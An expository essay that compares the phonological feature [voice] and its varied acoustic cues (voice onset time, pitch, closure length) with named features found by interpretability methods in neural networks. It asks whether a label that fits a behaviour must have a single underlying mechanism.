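# Phonological voicing as a model for named features in neural networks: must one label have one underlying cause?

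## Two meanings of "feature": in the study of speech and in the study of neural networks

Linguists use voicing to distinguish the English consonants /b/, /d/ and /g/, which they call voiced, from /p/, /t/ and /k/, which they call voiceless. Voicing is one of a few dozen phonological features, often called "distinctive features", which are labels that describe how the sounds of a language differ and which of them behave alike.

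Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of artificial neural networks, also speak of features. They search a network's internal numbers for patterns that go with something a person can name, such as Texas or a refusal to answer, and give each pattern that name. The name can correctly describe what the network does without establishing what produces the behaviour. Phoneticians face the same difficulty with voicing. The physical difference between voiced and voiceless consonants changes with position, speaker and language, and phoneticians disagree about whether this variation has a single underlying cause. The question in both fields is whether a name that fits must have one mechanism behind it.

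### Speech sounds and the label [voice]

A phoneme is a unit of sound that can distinguish one word of a language from another. English /p/ and /b/ are different phonemes because *pat* and *bat* are different words. Slashes enclose phonemes, and square brackets enclose either a sound as a speaker makes it, as in [b], or the name of a phonological feature, as in [voice].

The six consonants above are all stops. To make a stop, a speaker blocks the airflow completely somewhere in the mouth (the closure) and then lets it go (the release), usually with a short burst of noise. The lips make the closure for /p/ and /b/, and the front of the tongue makes it for /t/ and /d/.

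The vocal folds, further down in the larynx, are two bands of tissue that vibrate when they lie close together and air passes between them. The rate of vibration is the fundamental frequency, or f0, which listeners hear as pitch. The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies of the resulting sound more than others, creating peaks called formants, which phoneticians number from the lowest, F1, upward. If the vocal folds are still apart at the release, air rushes out with a breathy noise, called aspiration, before vibration begins. Most English speakers can feel this air on a hand held in front of the mouth when they say *pie*.

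In 1964 Leigh Lisker and Arthur Abramson proposed a single measurement for much of this, using recordings from 11 languages. Voice onset time (VOT) is the time from the release of a stop to the start of vocal fold vibration. Abramson and Whalen (2017) explain in *Voice Onset Time (VOT) at 50* that the release counts as zero, so vibration that starts during the closure gives a negative value. In Whalen's own recording of a [ga], vibration began with the closure, and the VOT is −134 milliseconds. A stop with a VOT at or just above zero has little or no aspiration, and one with a longer positive VOT has aspiration until the vibration starts.

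VOT is also a cue, a measurable property of the input that shifts judgements of whether a label applies. Lisker and Abramson tested this with artificial syllables running from /ba/ to /pa/, which are still available to download from Haskins Laboratories' *Legacy* page. A synthesiser started the vibration anywhere from 150 milliseconds before the release to 150 after it, in steps of 10. Setting a quantity to a chosen value and observing what changes is an intervention, a method also used to study neural networks. Another cue is f0. Abramson and Whalen report that it tends to start higher after a voiceless stop, and that changing it in synthetic speech moves the VOT value at which listeners switch categories.

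The phonological feature [voice] has no milliseconds in it. It takes the value plus or minus, and together with a few other features it sorts the stops like this:

| Phoneme | [voice] | [labial] (made with the lips) | [coronal] (made with the front of the tongue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| /p/ | − | + | − |
| /b/ | + | + | − |
| /t/ | − | − | + |
| /d/ | + | − | + |

The labels distinguish sounds, as when [voice] alone separates /t/ from /d/. They also group sounds, since a rule can apply to every sound that shares certain values. Pepe's *What's Natural About Natural Classes?* gives the example of American English *cutter*, where the /t/ becomes a quick tap of the tongue. The same happens to /d/ between vowels, so the rule specifies the features that the two consonants share and leaves out [voice]. Linguists call a set of sounds defined by a few shared feature values a natural class.

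### Looking inside a neural network

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text in small pieces and calculates which piece should come next. As it does so, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers, called activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what happens in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas, a word that does not appear in the prompt.

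Single units (neurons) often respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity, so researchers look for a concept such as Texas in directions instead. If the activations at some point in the network form a vector *h*, a direction is another vector φ in the same space, and the projection φᵀ*h* measures how far *h* points that way. The linear representation hypothesis is that such directions represent concepts. In its strong form, the activations are roughly a weighted sum of these directions, *h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each weight α gives the strength of one concept in the current input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

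One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier (often a logistic regression) that predicts a property from the activations. For example, a researcher could train a probe to tell prompts about Texan cities from prompts about Californian ones. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the network may not use it.

A probe needs to know in advance what it is looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that turns *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from *z*. In the standard version, training minimises

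‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where D(*z*) is the rebuilt copy. The squared difference penalises a bad copy, and the λ term keeps most of *z* at zero. Each entry of *z* has its own direction, and researchers usually name it after reading the texts on which it is most active. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE, a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates part of the network's calculation instead of copying its activations. It had 30 million features. By hand, they gathered those with related meanings into groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

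A label of this sort is a guess until someone tests it by intervening on the network. Ablation switches off a direction or unit to show what is lost. Lindsey and colleagues went further and set groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal value. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Steering instead adds or strengthens a pattern. The model answered "Sacramento" after they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland.

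Researchers use such results to draw a circuit, a diagram of which parts of the network feed which others. Here "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". A circuit describes a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and the interactions between them that produce a given effect, but it may not describe the whole mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step route coexists with a "shortcut" that skips the intermediate step. They also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

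### Three uses of one word

"Feature" can thus mean a phonologist's label, an acoustic property of the signal, or a direction or unit in a network. The acoustic use is common in phonetics and speech engineering. Haskins Laboratories, for instance, calls VOT "a feature of the production of stop consonants". According to Abramson and Whalen, most phonologists instead treat VOT as part of how a feature such as [voice] is realised, meaning the physical form that the label takes in a given case.

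All three uses can meet in a single paper. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, took phonological features from PanPhon, a database that gives each speech sound a plus, a minus or a zero for each of 21 labels. For comparison they computed spectral features, which summarise the energy of the sound at different frequencies. Then they looked for directions in networks trained on recorded speech. Their voicing direction is the average activation vector for voiced consonants minus the average for voiceless ones. If such directions exist, sounds should obey a kind of arithmetic:

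[b] ≈ [p] + ([d] − [t])

A footnote in the paper equates voicing with vibration of the vocal folds, but Choi and colleagues measured the spectral centre of gravity, roughly the frequency around which the sound's energy is centred, to check that the direction affects the sound. The label, the vibration and the acoustic measurement are different things, and a result about one applies to another only if the two vary together in the sounds being studied. It helps to keep "phonological feature" for the label, "cue" for an acoustic property that shifts the judgement, and "named feature" for a direction, unit or behaviour of a network that people have named in ordinary words.

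Even in the study of speech, researchers disagree about what a feature is. Volenec's *The Neurobiological Reality of Phonological Features* contrasts two views. Theo Vennemann and Peter Ladefoged wrote in 1971 that each basic feature consists of "a single measurable property" that sounds have to varying degrees. Morris Halle, one of the founders of feature theory, held that features are abstract and have only correlates in articulation and acoustics. Volenec sides with Halle and proposes that features are circuits in the brain. On this account, phonetic names such as "labial" are a convenience for researchers, and "feature 6" would work just as well.

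Interpretability has a similar dispute. The Alignment Forum post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* distinguishes two meanings of "feature": the true building blocks of a network's algorithm, and noticeable properties of the input that the network represents and researchers can manipulate. Its author knows of no features that are definitely true building blocks outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks. The post adds that people doing theoretical work often just assume that features exist. It classes the features studied by Lindsey and colleagues as manipulable properties, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

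### Who has compared the two fields

People were looking for phonetic categories inside neural networks long before "interpretability" became a common term. In *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, Elman and Zipser trained networks to label speech sounds, with up to 95% accuracy on sounds already cut out of the recording. The networks had to develop their own internal representations to do this. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) dates this work to 1988 and describes one network that learned nine types of syllable with only six hidden units. Elman and Zipser plotted each unit's responses to see whether it was specific to particular sounds.

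The explicit comparison with distinctive features came later, in Benzon's blog note *Distinctive features in phonology and "polysemanticity" in neural networks* (2023). English has between 38 and 49 phonemes, depending on the variety, and Roman Jakobson and Halle described them all as combinations of just 14 features. Benzon suspected that 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of network features in the same way, with each feature represented by a distinct but overlapping set of neurons.

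Benzon's comparison works well as an account of how a few units can encode many things. But it pairs the phoneme with the network's feature, and the phonological feature with the *neuron*. This pairing fits [voice] awkwardly, because linguists can state what [voice] means, while a polysemantic neuron responds to things with no evident connection. Benzon's note also does not address what produces the property that a label names. For that question, [voice] is better paired with a named feature, since each is a human label for a property that may or may not have a single underlying cause.

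Pepe used an SAE to invent a new set of distinctive features. From a record of some 13,000 historical sound changes, Pepe worked out which of 50 common phonemes tend to turn into which others. An SAE with 15 internal units learned to reproduce these links perfectly, but the units were harder to name. One was named "Non-i vowels, liquids, fricatives, voiced stops", although its list of sounds includes /g/ but not /b/ or /d/. Pepe concedes that the units represent natural classes less richly than the traditional features do.

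More recent work mostly takes its labels from phonetics and looks for them in speech networks. *AudioSAE* (2026) reports that one or two learned features are enough to distinguish a given vowel from the others. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) builds on the directions of Choi and colleagues and treats the plus and minus values of each phonological feature as separate channels. Both start from existing labels. A good match shows that the network carries information about a label, but not how many separate processes supply that information.

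### One name, how many mechanisms?

In a toy case from the Alignment Forum post, a network names the objects in pictures, which are eggs or cubes that are either blue or red. The network might store colour and shape separately and combine them. One could equally describe it as having four directions, one for each kind of object. If the test set has only twenty pictures, a list of twenty memorised answers would also describe its behaviour correctly. The post suggests that an SAE might move from two features to four and then to twenty as it gets larger. The label "red egg" would fit the same behaviour in all three descriptions, but the number of parts behind it would differ.

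Interventions narrow the choice of explanations, but they can miss other routes to the same behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a language model declines a request. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing. The model may also represent refusal in other layers, or in a form that is not a direction. Someone who expects to catch every refusal by monitoring that one direction is assuming that everything labelled "refusal" has the same mechanism.

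Under Vennemann and Ladefoged's definition, a feature consists of a single measurable property, so [voice] would by definition have a single physical basis. On Volenec's view, [voice] could correspond to one brain circuit and still take many articulatory and acoustic forms.

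## Voicing: one label, many physical realisations

If [voice] is a single measurable property, vocal fold vibration is the obvious candidate. Linguists have long called a stop "voiced" if the vocal folds vibrate while the mouth is closed, and "voiceless" if the closure is silent. This definition works for many languages, and for English stops between vowels. But at the start of an English word, most speakers keep the closure silent for both /b/ and /p/, so by this definition both are voiceless.

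Lisker and Abramson (1964), in *A Cross-Language Study of Voicing in Initial Stops*, responded by replacing the yes-or-no question with voice onset time (VOT). They treated aspiration as an automatic result of late vibration, so one number could cover both voicing and aspiration. They tested how well VOT separated the stops of other languages, and it did so very well in most of them. But their tables also show that the label alone is not enough to predict the timing of the vibration.

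### Across languages

Lisker and Abramson recorded 17 speakers and measured VOT on spectrograms, which plot the energy at each frequency over time. They rounded each measurement to the nearest 5 milliseconds (ms). For /b/ and /p/ at the start of words spoken in isolation, four of the languages came out like this:

| Language | Speakers | /b/: mean VOT (range), ms | /p/: mean VOT (range), ms |
|---|---|---|---|
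| Puerto Rican Spanish | 2 | −138 (−235 to −60) | +4 (0 to +15) |
| Hungarian | 2 | −90 (−125 to −65) | +2 (0 to +10) |
| Dutch | 1 | −85 (−145 to −50) | +10 (0 to +30) |
| English | 4 | +1 (0 to +5) | +58 (+20 to +120) |

English /b/ and Spanish /p/ nearly coincide. Every English /b/ included in the +1 average falls within the range of Spanish /p/, yet linguists call the English sound voiced and the Spanish one voiceless. On this measure, English /b/ and Spanish /b/ are alike only in that vibration starts earlier than it does for /p/ in the same language.

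The mean of +1 ms covers only 51 of the 68 recordings of English /b/. In the other 17, the vocal folds began to vibrate an average of 101 ms before the release. A single mean for all 68 would be about −25 ms, which is typical of neither group, so Lisker and Abramson reported the two groups separately.

Across all 11 languages, the measurements cluster around three values, roughly −100, +10 and +75 ms. Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Tamil use the two lower clusters for their two series of stops, and Cantonese uses the two upper ones, as did most of the English speakers. The middle cluster therefore counts as voiceless in Spanish and as voiced in English. None of the languages with two series paired the lowest cluster with the highest, although Abramson and Whalen cite later work on Modern Hebrew in which many speakers pair early vibration with a moderately long delay.

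Hindi has four series of stops, and VOT cannot distinguish all of them. For the stops made with the lips, the one Hindi speaker averaged −85 ms for /b/, −61 for the "voiced aspirate" /bʱ/, +13 for /p/ and +70 for the aspirated /pʰ/. VOT separates the two voiced series from the two voiceless ones, but the ranges of the two voiced series overlap almost completely, and the dental pair /d/ and /dʱ/ has the same average, −87 ms. The voiced series differ in the kind of vibration. After the release of a voiced aspirate, the vocal folds vibrate while letting air leak through, which gives a breathy sound. Aspiration is therefore not always just the result of vibration starting late, since a voiced aspirate has both aspiration and early vibration.

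All three Korean stop series have positive VOTs at the start of a word, and the ranges of the lower two overlap, with averages of 7 and 18 ms for labial stops. After a vowel, vocal fold vibration often continues unbroken into the closure of stops in the series with the middle VOT. Lisker and Abramson found it difficult to see why this happens in the middle series rather than the one with the lowest VOT, where one would expect it.

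Even within English, no single VOT value separates voiced stops from voiceless ones. Stops made further back in the mouth tend to have longer VOTs, so /g/ ranges up to 35 ms while /p/ starts at 20 ms. A stop with a VOT of 25 ms could be a voiced /g/ or a voiceless /p/, so classifying it requires knowing where in the mouth the speaker made it.

### Across speakers and positions

The 17 early-vibrating examples of English /b/ came from one man, whom Lisker and Abramson call TR. He started vibration before the release in 41 of 42 recordings of /b/, /d/ and /g/. A second speaker did so in 2 of 58 recordings, and the other two did so in none of their 54 and 56. In isolated words, then, each speaker was almost entirely consistent. TR's /b/ resembles a Spanish /b/, while the other speakers' /b/ resembles a Spanish /p/, though both have the same label in English.

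Later studies with more than four speakers also found consistent differences between individuals. In *Individual talker and token covariation in production of multiple cues*, Clayards recorded 20 speakers of American and Canadian English reading words such as *beach* and *peach*. VOT for both /b/ and /p/ differed significantly between speakers, as did the pitch at the start of the vowel after /b/. Abramson and Whalen add that people with a long VOT for /k/ usually have long VOTs for /t/ and /p/ too. Speakers seem to choose one setting for the larynx and use it for all three consonants.

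The same speaker can also switch from one realisation to the other when saying the same word. When Whalen said *books* on its own, the /b/ had a VOT of +5 ms. In *two books* it was −67 ms, because the vibration of the preceding vowel continued through the closure. English speakers also vary /p/ by position, dropping the aspiration after /s/, as in *spot*. VOT alone does not determine which of these differences deserve a label. As Lisker points out in *Measurement for measurement's sake* (1995), it separates the aspirated and unaspirated kinds of /p/, /t/ and /k/ just as it separates /p/ from /b/, but linguists customarily treat only the difference between /p/ and /b/ as relevant to the phonology.

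VOT values are closer together in connected speech. At the start of sentences, the average for English /p/ fell from 58 ms to 28 ms, and its range (10 to 45 ms) overlapped with that of /b/ without early vibration (0 to 15 ms). Inside a sentence, however, vibration often continues unbroken through an English /b/, which separates it from /p/ more clearly than any difference in VOT after the release. In *Voice Timing for Stop Classification in Conversational English*, Abramson and Lisker (1995) examined the stops in two conversations, checking whether vibration was interrupted and, if so, how long the break lasted relative to the release. They concluded that the control of timing is "quite robust even in running speech". Speakers keep the two series distinct, but the physical form of the difference depends on what comes before the stop.

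### German stops between vowels

German shows the effect of position most clearly, because we have counts for the same speakers in different positions. *Empirical Evidence for Laryngeal Features* (Beckman, Jessen and Ringen, 2013) uses Jessen's earlier recordings of six German speakers. At the start of an utterance, only one of the six produced more than half of the /b/, /d/ and /g/ sounds with early vibration. All six aspirated /p/, /t/ and /k/, for 74 ms on average.

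Between vowels, however, the German speakers fully voiced 62.5% of the stops in twelve words such as *Liebe* ("love") and *Wiege* ("cradle"). A stop counted as fully voiced if the vocal folds vibrated for at least 90% of the closure. (This average gives the two women as much weight as the four men, who had higher scores, so the share of all the recordings was probably nearer 70%.) By comparison, 14 Russian speakers from St Petersburg started vibration early in 97.5% of /b/, /d/ and /g/ at the start of words, and fully voiced 97.5% of the same stops between vowels.

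Beckman and colleagues infer that Russian speakers aim for vibration and German speakers do not. Between vowels, the vocal folds are already vibrating, so some vibration often continues into the closure if the speaker does nothing to stop it. Beckman and colleagues call this "passive voicing". It should vary with whatever helps or hinders airflow, and in German it did. The women's stops were less often fully voiced than the men's, which the researchers explain partly by air pressure. In a shorter vocal tract, pressure builds up faster behind the closed mouth, and vibration stops once too little air is passing between the vocal folds.

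They found a similar contrast for stops at the start of a word in the middle of a sentence. After a vowel, the German speakers' vocal folds vibrated for an average of 55% of the closure in /b/ and /d/ and 42% in /g/. Another researcher's figure for five speakers of Southern British English was 57%, and for Russian it was 94.6%. The German speakers varied widely. One man had vibration in only 15 to 18% of the closure, depending on the consonant, and one woman had it in 83 to 88%. Women generally have less vibration than men, so vocal tract size cannot fully explain this variation. The woman's figures are also close enough to the Russian average to suggest that some Germans may aim for vibration, at least some of the time.

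### Is [voice] the right label for German and English?

One can accept this much physical variation under a single label, or change the label. By 1964 some linguists had changed it, renaming the English series "fortis" and "lenis", for strong and weak articulation. They argued that this difference holds in every position, while vibration does not. Lisker and Abramson objected that nobody had found a reliable physical measure of articulatory strength. They suspected that the new terms applied everywhere only because they were vague, and that they might be "merely phoneme-class labels masquerading as phonetic categories".

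The current dispute is about a more definite alternative, [spread glottis]. The glottis is the gap between the vocal folds, and speakers hold it wide open to produce aspiration. In the version of feature theory that Beckman and colleagues use, a sound either has a feature or lacks it, with no minus value. The two sides then assign features as follows:

| Stops | Traditional analysis | [spread glottis] analysis |
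|---|---|---|
| Russian /b d g/ | [voice] | [voice] |
| Russian /p t k/ | no feature | no feature |
| German and English /b d g/ | [voice] | no feature |
| German and English /p t k/ | no feature | [spread glottis] |

The traditional analysis applies one label to both Russian stops with early vocal fold vibration and German stops without it. On the alternative analysis, German speakers actively control the larynx only to open the glottis for /p/, /t/ and /k/. They have no laryngeal target for /b/, /d/ and /g/, and the vocal folds vibrate during these stops where vibration occurs easily.

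Part of the evidence for the alternative comes from slow speech. Beckman and colleagues cite experiments on French, English and Thai, which has all three kinds of stop. When people speak more slowly, early vibration gets longer in French and Thai, and aspiration gets longer in English and Thai. Stops with a VOT just above zero hardly change in any of the three languages. If slow speech lengthens whatever the speaker is deliberately producing, then English speakers are deliberately producing aspiration, and their /b/ is the stop without it. In Swedish, which contrasts early vibration with aspiration, both get longer.

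In languages like Russian, a voiced stop can make the consonant next to it voiced. According to Iverson and Salmons, whom Beckman and colleagues follow, this happens only in languages of that type. We would expect this if German and English have no [voice] feature to pass on, so it is a further argument that they lack one.

Beckman and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that German /b/ and Russian /p/ are alike on this analysis, since neither has a feature and both have short positive VOTs at the start of an utterance. Russian /p/ should therefore also pick up vibration between vowels, but it does not. In two examples, vibration died out after 20% and 11% of the closure. They answer that the yes-or-no features turn into degrees before a speaker articulates a sound. A Russian /b/ might get 9 for [voice] and a Russian /p/ 1, while a German /p/ gets 9 for [spread glottis] and a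 German /b/ gets 1. They then assume that passive vibration cannot override a degree of [voice]. Vibration can therefore continue in a German /b/, which has no degree of [voice], but not in a Russian /p/, which has one.

The second objection is that the unaspirated stops in Icelandic, Danish and Mandarin stay voiceless between vowels, though they too should lack a feature. For Icelandic and Danish, Beckman and colleagues reply that these stops have an intermediate degree of [spread glottis], say 5, which is enough to stop the vocal folds vibrating. This answer has independent support. Recordings of muscle activity show that Danish speakers actively open the glottis a little for /b/, and the opening in the corresponding Icelandic stops is much larger than in German. Their answer about Russian has no such support and depends on a rule that they introduce because it gives the right result.

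Pitch fits the traditional grouping better than timing does. According to Abramson and Whalen, pitch is higher after voiceless stops in both Spanish and English, regardless of VOT. A Spanish /p/ thus resembles an English /b/ in its timing and an English /p/ in its effect on pitch. Clayards likewise notes that the link between [voice] and pitch holds across languages that produce the contrast very differently. Why pitch follows the label is part of a larger debate about why the cues to voicing occur together.

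Changing the label only partly resolves the mismatch between labels and physical facts. On the [spread glottis] analysis, German /b/ and Icelandic /b/ both have no feature, yet they behave differently between vowels. Beckman and colleagues also say that [voice] does not require vocal fold vibration, since it has other cues. They have split one label into two that are each closer to an action of the larynx, but they still need a layer of numbers between the label and the sound.

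### Sixteen differences between "rapid" and "rabid"

In the middle of a word, between vowels, English is at its simplest. The vocal folds normally vibrate during the /b/ of *rabid* and stop during the /p/ of *rapid*, so vibration alone is enough to tell recordings of the two words apart. Lisker (1986), in *“Voicing” in English*, nevertheless counted as many as 16 acoustic properties that might affect which of the two words a listener reports. Clayards names nine of them:

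- vibration during the closure
- the length of the closure
- the length of the vowel before it
- VOT
- the strength of the burst at the release
- pitch just before and just after the closure (two properties)
- F1, the lowest formant, just before and just after the closure (two properties)

To find out what one of these properties contributes, a researcher would ideally compare two words that differ only in that property. Such pairs hardly ever occur in natural speech. Lisker's *Orchestrating Acoustic Cues to Linguistic Effect* (1987) describes how he made them by editing recordings. He took one recording each of *I think it's rapid* and *I think it's rabid* by the same American speaker, and varied three properties, each with two values, in every combination. This gave eight versions of each sentence, or 16 in all.

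Lisker set the closure to 60 ms, typical of the speaker's /b/, or 120 ms, typical of the /p/. He left it silent or filled it with the vocal fold vibration from the original /b/. The stretch before the closure, which is mostly the vowel, was 270 ms in *rabid* and 190 ms in *rapid*. For the edited versions, he changed both to 230 ms, a length that occurs naturally in both words. Twelve American listeners with no training in phonetics heard each version five times, in random order, and identified the word.

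| What Lisker changed | *rabid* recording: still heard as "rabid" | *rapid* recording: still heard as "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | 100% |
| vowel length | 100% | 100% |
| closure length | 100% | 98% |
| vibration | 95% | 12% |
| vowel length and closure length | 97% | 62% |
| vowel length and vibration | 93% | 10% |
| closure length and vibration | 15% | 13% |
| all three | 8% | 8% |

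The 62% is uncertain because Lisker writes that this combination produced mostly "rabid" responses, which contradicts the table. Either way, listeners were divided.

Vibration is not necessary for hearing "rabid", since listeners still heard "rabid" 95% of the time when Lisker removed it. It is nearly sufficient, since in each of the eight versions with vibration, whichever recording they came from, at least 87% of the responses were "rabid". This agrees with Lisker's 1986 remark that English speakers assign any stop with vibration to /b/, /d/ or /g/, but may assign a stop without it to either series. A silent closure is close to necessary for hearing "rapid" but is not sufficient, because silence made a *rabid* recording sound like "rapid" only when the closure was also long.

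The left-hand column shows how changing one cue at a time can mislead a researcher. When the starting word was *rabid*, removing vibration alone lowered "rabid" responses by 5 percentage points, and neither of the other two changes alone lowered them. Removing vibration and lengthening the closure together left 15% of responses at "rabid", though adding their separate effects would predict 95%. A researcher who tested only single changes from *rabid* would naturally conclude that none of the three matters much. One who started from *rapid* would conclude that vibration is decisive and the length of the closure is irrelevant. Both would be wrong despite running their experiments correctly. Researchers who switch off parts of a neural network one at a time run the same risk.

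This result would follow if each cue contributed some evidence and listeners reported "rabid" whenever the total was high enough. An unedited *rabid* would exceed that threshold by enough that it could lose any one of the three cues, or its original vowel length and either of the others, and listeners would still report "rabid". The total would fall below the threshold only if the word lost both the vibration and the short closure. Phoneticians speak of a trading relation when a change in one cue can offset a change in another, and as Clayards points out, trading relations will appear whenever listeners use several cues to make one judgement. The percentages therefore cannot show whether listeners merge vibration and closure length into a single quality or weigh them separately when they decide.

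The table also contains evidence of cues that Lisker did not edit. When the *rabid* recording has no vibration and the altered vowel, and the *rapid* recording has the altered vowel and a short closure, the two match on all three edited properties. Both have a silent closure of 60 ms after a stretch of 230 ms. Yet listeners heard "rabid" 93% of the time for the version made from *rabid* and 38% for the version made from *rapid*, or perhaps 62% if the text is right and the table wrong. Something else in the recordings must account for the gap, presumably some of the other 13 properties on the list. Testing all 16 in every combination, with two values each, would require 65,536 versions of each recording.

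These results come from one speaker, one pair of words and two values per cue, and a finer series of closure lengths might have shown gradual effects that two values conceal. Still, they support Lisker's conclusion that whether an acoustic property affects the listener depends heavily on the other properties around it. Linguists usually expect a phonological feature, by contrast, to be able to distinguish words in at least some languages regardless of what other features the words have. Lisker added that the conditions in which some cues alone determine which word a listener hears may exist only in a laboratory.

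None of this need be a problem for recognising speech. Toscano and McMurray (2012), in *Voicing in English revisited*, measured 12 possible cues in made-up two-syllable words containing one of the six English stops. Some cues were much more useful than others, and a statistical classifier that combined them identified voiced and voiceless stops accurately. They argue that listeners can also combine cues to resolve the ambiguity of any one, without first having to work out the movements the speaker made.

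A classifier of this kind can succeed whether or not the cues have a common source. The 16 properties are acoustically varied, and Lisker found it hard to explain from the acoustics alone why they should all affect the same judgement. But he considered it plausible that most of them result mainly from "a relatively simple difference in the management of the larynx", combined with the closing and opening of the mouth.

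## What holds the voiced sounds together

There are four main explanations for why the cues to voicing occur together. Lisker suspected that most of them result from one difference in how speakers manage the larynx. Others argue that the cues sound alike, or that listeners simply learn which cues accompany which. Many phonologists say instead that the sounds belong together because the grammatical rules of a language treat them as a group. More than one of these explanations can be true, since the larynx could produce the cues together while listeners still have to learn that it does. But only Lisker's explanation would give [voice] a single physical mechanism, and the evidence for it is better than the many different ways of producing voicing might suggest.

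### One adjustment of the larynx

Speakers can close their lips directly, but they can make their vocal folds vibrate only indirectly. As Lisker and Abramson explain, a speaker can only bring the folds close together and supply air. Pressure from the lungs then blows the folds apart, and a puff of air escapes. The folds snap back because of their own tension and because the rushing air lowers the pressure between them. The speaker controls the size of the glottis and when it changes.

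Several cues to voicing could follow from the state of the glottis alone. If the glottis is still wide open when the lips release a /p/, the stop has both a long VOT and aspiration. Lisker and Abramson believed that the state of the glottis would also explain why F1 starts late after such stops, why the strength of the burst differs, and why the contrast survives in a whisper. They credited the idea to Gunnar Fant, who in 1960 had used the glottis to explain a set of acoustic properties that other linguists attributed to the force of articulation. They wrote that voicing, aspiration and force may all be "plausible consequences of a single underlying variable".

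More direct evidence came from shining a strong light down onto the larynx and measuring how much came out through the skin of the neck, which shows how far the glottis is open. In English voiceless stops between voiced sounds, the glottis opened abruptly every time, but the vocal folds did not always stop vibrating. In one recording of *depict*, they kept vibrating, though more weakly, for as long as the glottis was open. This recording would be an exception if /p/ were defined by the absence of vibration, but not if it were defined by the opening of the glottis. Only two people had tried the apparatus, so this is an illustration more than a result, but it shows how a cause (the glottis opening) can be more regular than its best-known effect (the vibration stopping).

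Later work with optical fibres supported the same conclusion. In *Glottal Modes in Consonant Distinctions*, Lisker and Abramson report that the cartilages at the back of the vocal folds usually moved apart even in English voiceless stops without aspiration, but did not detectably move in a large majority of voiced stops. This was hard to reconcile with Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens's theory, which required a special adjustment of the larynx for voiced stops. Speakers seemed instead to do something to stop the vibration and otherwise leave the larynx alone. Lisker and Abramson also cite measurements by Chin-Wu Kim, who found that aspiration is more prominent the wider the glottis is at the release.

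Gestural theories turn this into a general account of speech. Haskins Laboratories' *Gestural Model* defines a gesture as a unit of articulatory action that forms and releases a constriction, such as the closing of the lips at the start of *ban*. According to Articulatory Phonology, the best-known theory of this type, most languages with two series of stops distinguish them by the presence or absence of a glottal gesture. Abramson and Whalen attribute the different voice onset times to differences in the timing and size of that gesture.

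English /b/ and Spanish /p/ have nearly the same VOT but opposite labels, which is one of the strongest arguments against a common cause. That argument would no longer hold if Spanish speakers open the glottis for /p/, briefly and early, and English speakers make no glottal gesture for /b/. The two sounds would then have different causes that happen to give nearly the same measurement. The label would follow the gesture, and VOT would be a poor guide to both. Abramson and Whalen find such analyses promising but not yet fully developed, and say that simple acoustic measurements are inadequate for assessing the gesture itself.

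Pitch seems harder to explain, since opening the glottis doesn't obviously make the next vowel start higher. In *The cricothyroid muscle in voicing control*, Löfqvist, Baer and colleagues (1989) recorded the electrical activity of the cricothyroid, a muscle that stretches the vocal folds, in two speakers of American English and one of Dutch. The muscle was more active for voiceless consonants than for voiced ones, and f0 at the start of the following vowel was higher. For affricates (sounds like the *ch* in *church*), one speaker showed no difference in muscle activity and a weaker difference in pitch. Löfqvist and colleagues conclude from the timing of the activity that speakers most likely tighten the folds to suppress vibration, and that the same mechanism raises the pitch.

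With pitch included, the larynx accounts for a good share of Lisker's 16 properties, but this explanation now involves two separate actions, opening the glottis and tightening the folds. A speaker could in principle do one without the other. Speakers can also keep vibration going by actions above the larynx, such as enlarging the throat or letting a little air escape through the nose. In the discussion printed with *Glottal Modes*, Rothenberg described a Hindi speaker who consistently let air escape through the nose. Lisker replied that one speaker is little evidence about speakers in general. He and Abramson concede that the glottis alone does not determine whether a stop has vibration, but they think no other factor is nearly as important.

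Some cues arise outside the larynx. The vocal folds alone can't keep the lips closed for another 60 milliseconds or shorten the preceding vowel, which is presumably why Lisker added mouth movements to his explanation.

The main objection is that the cues may occur together because speakers choose to combine them. *Phonetic Knowledge* (Kingston and Diehl, 1994) argues that the way speakers realise a phonological feature can be controlled as well as automatic, since it adapts flexibly to context. On this view, speakers might raise the pitch after /p/ because it helps listeners, and the muscle recordings would show only how they raise it.

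Hoole and Honda (2011), in *Automaticity vs. feature-enhancement in the control of segmental F0*, used recordings from the same muscle to test the two possibilities. They conclude that the pitch difference is basically a consequence of the articulation, but that speakers may then reinforce it. Researchers have a similar dispute about why vowels like the *ee* in *see* have a slightly higher pitch than vowels like the *a* in *father*. Some take the accompanying muscle activity as a sign that speakers intend the difference. Fowler and Brown object that the muscle does other things besides raising pitch, any of which might explain its activity. They also cite an argument that the benefit to listeners should be negligible. The first objection applies equally to stops, so muscle activity alone cannot settle whether speakers raise pitch on purpose.

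### Cues that sound alike

If speakers do choose to combine the cues, they should gain something by it. Kingston, Diehl and colleagues (2008) propose in *On the internal perceptual structure of distinctive features* that the cues have similar effects on the ear. A low F1, a low f0 and continued vibration during the closure all concentrate energy at low frequencies in and around a /b/. Speakers do the opposite for /p/. The cues therefore reinforce one another, making the two consonants sound more different than any one cue could.

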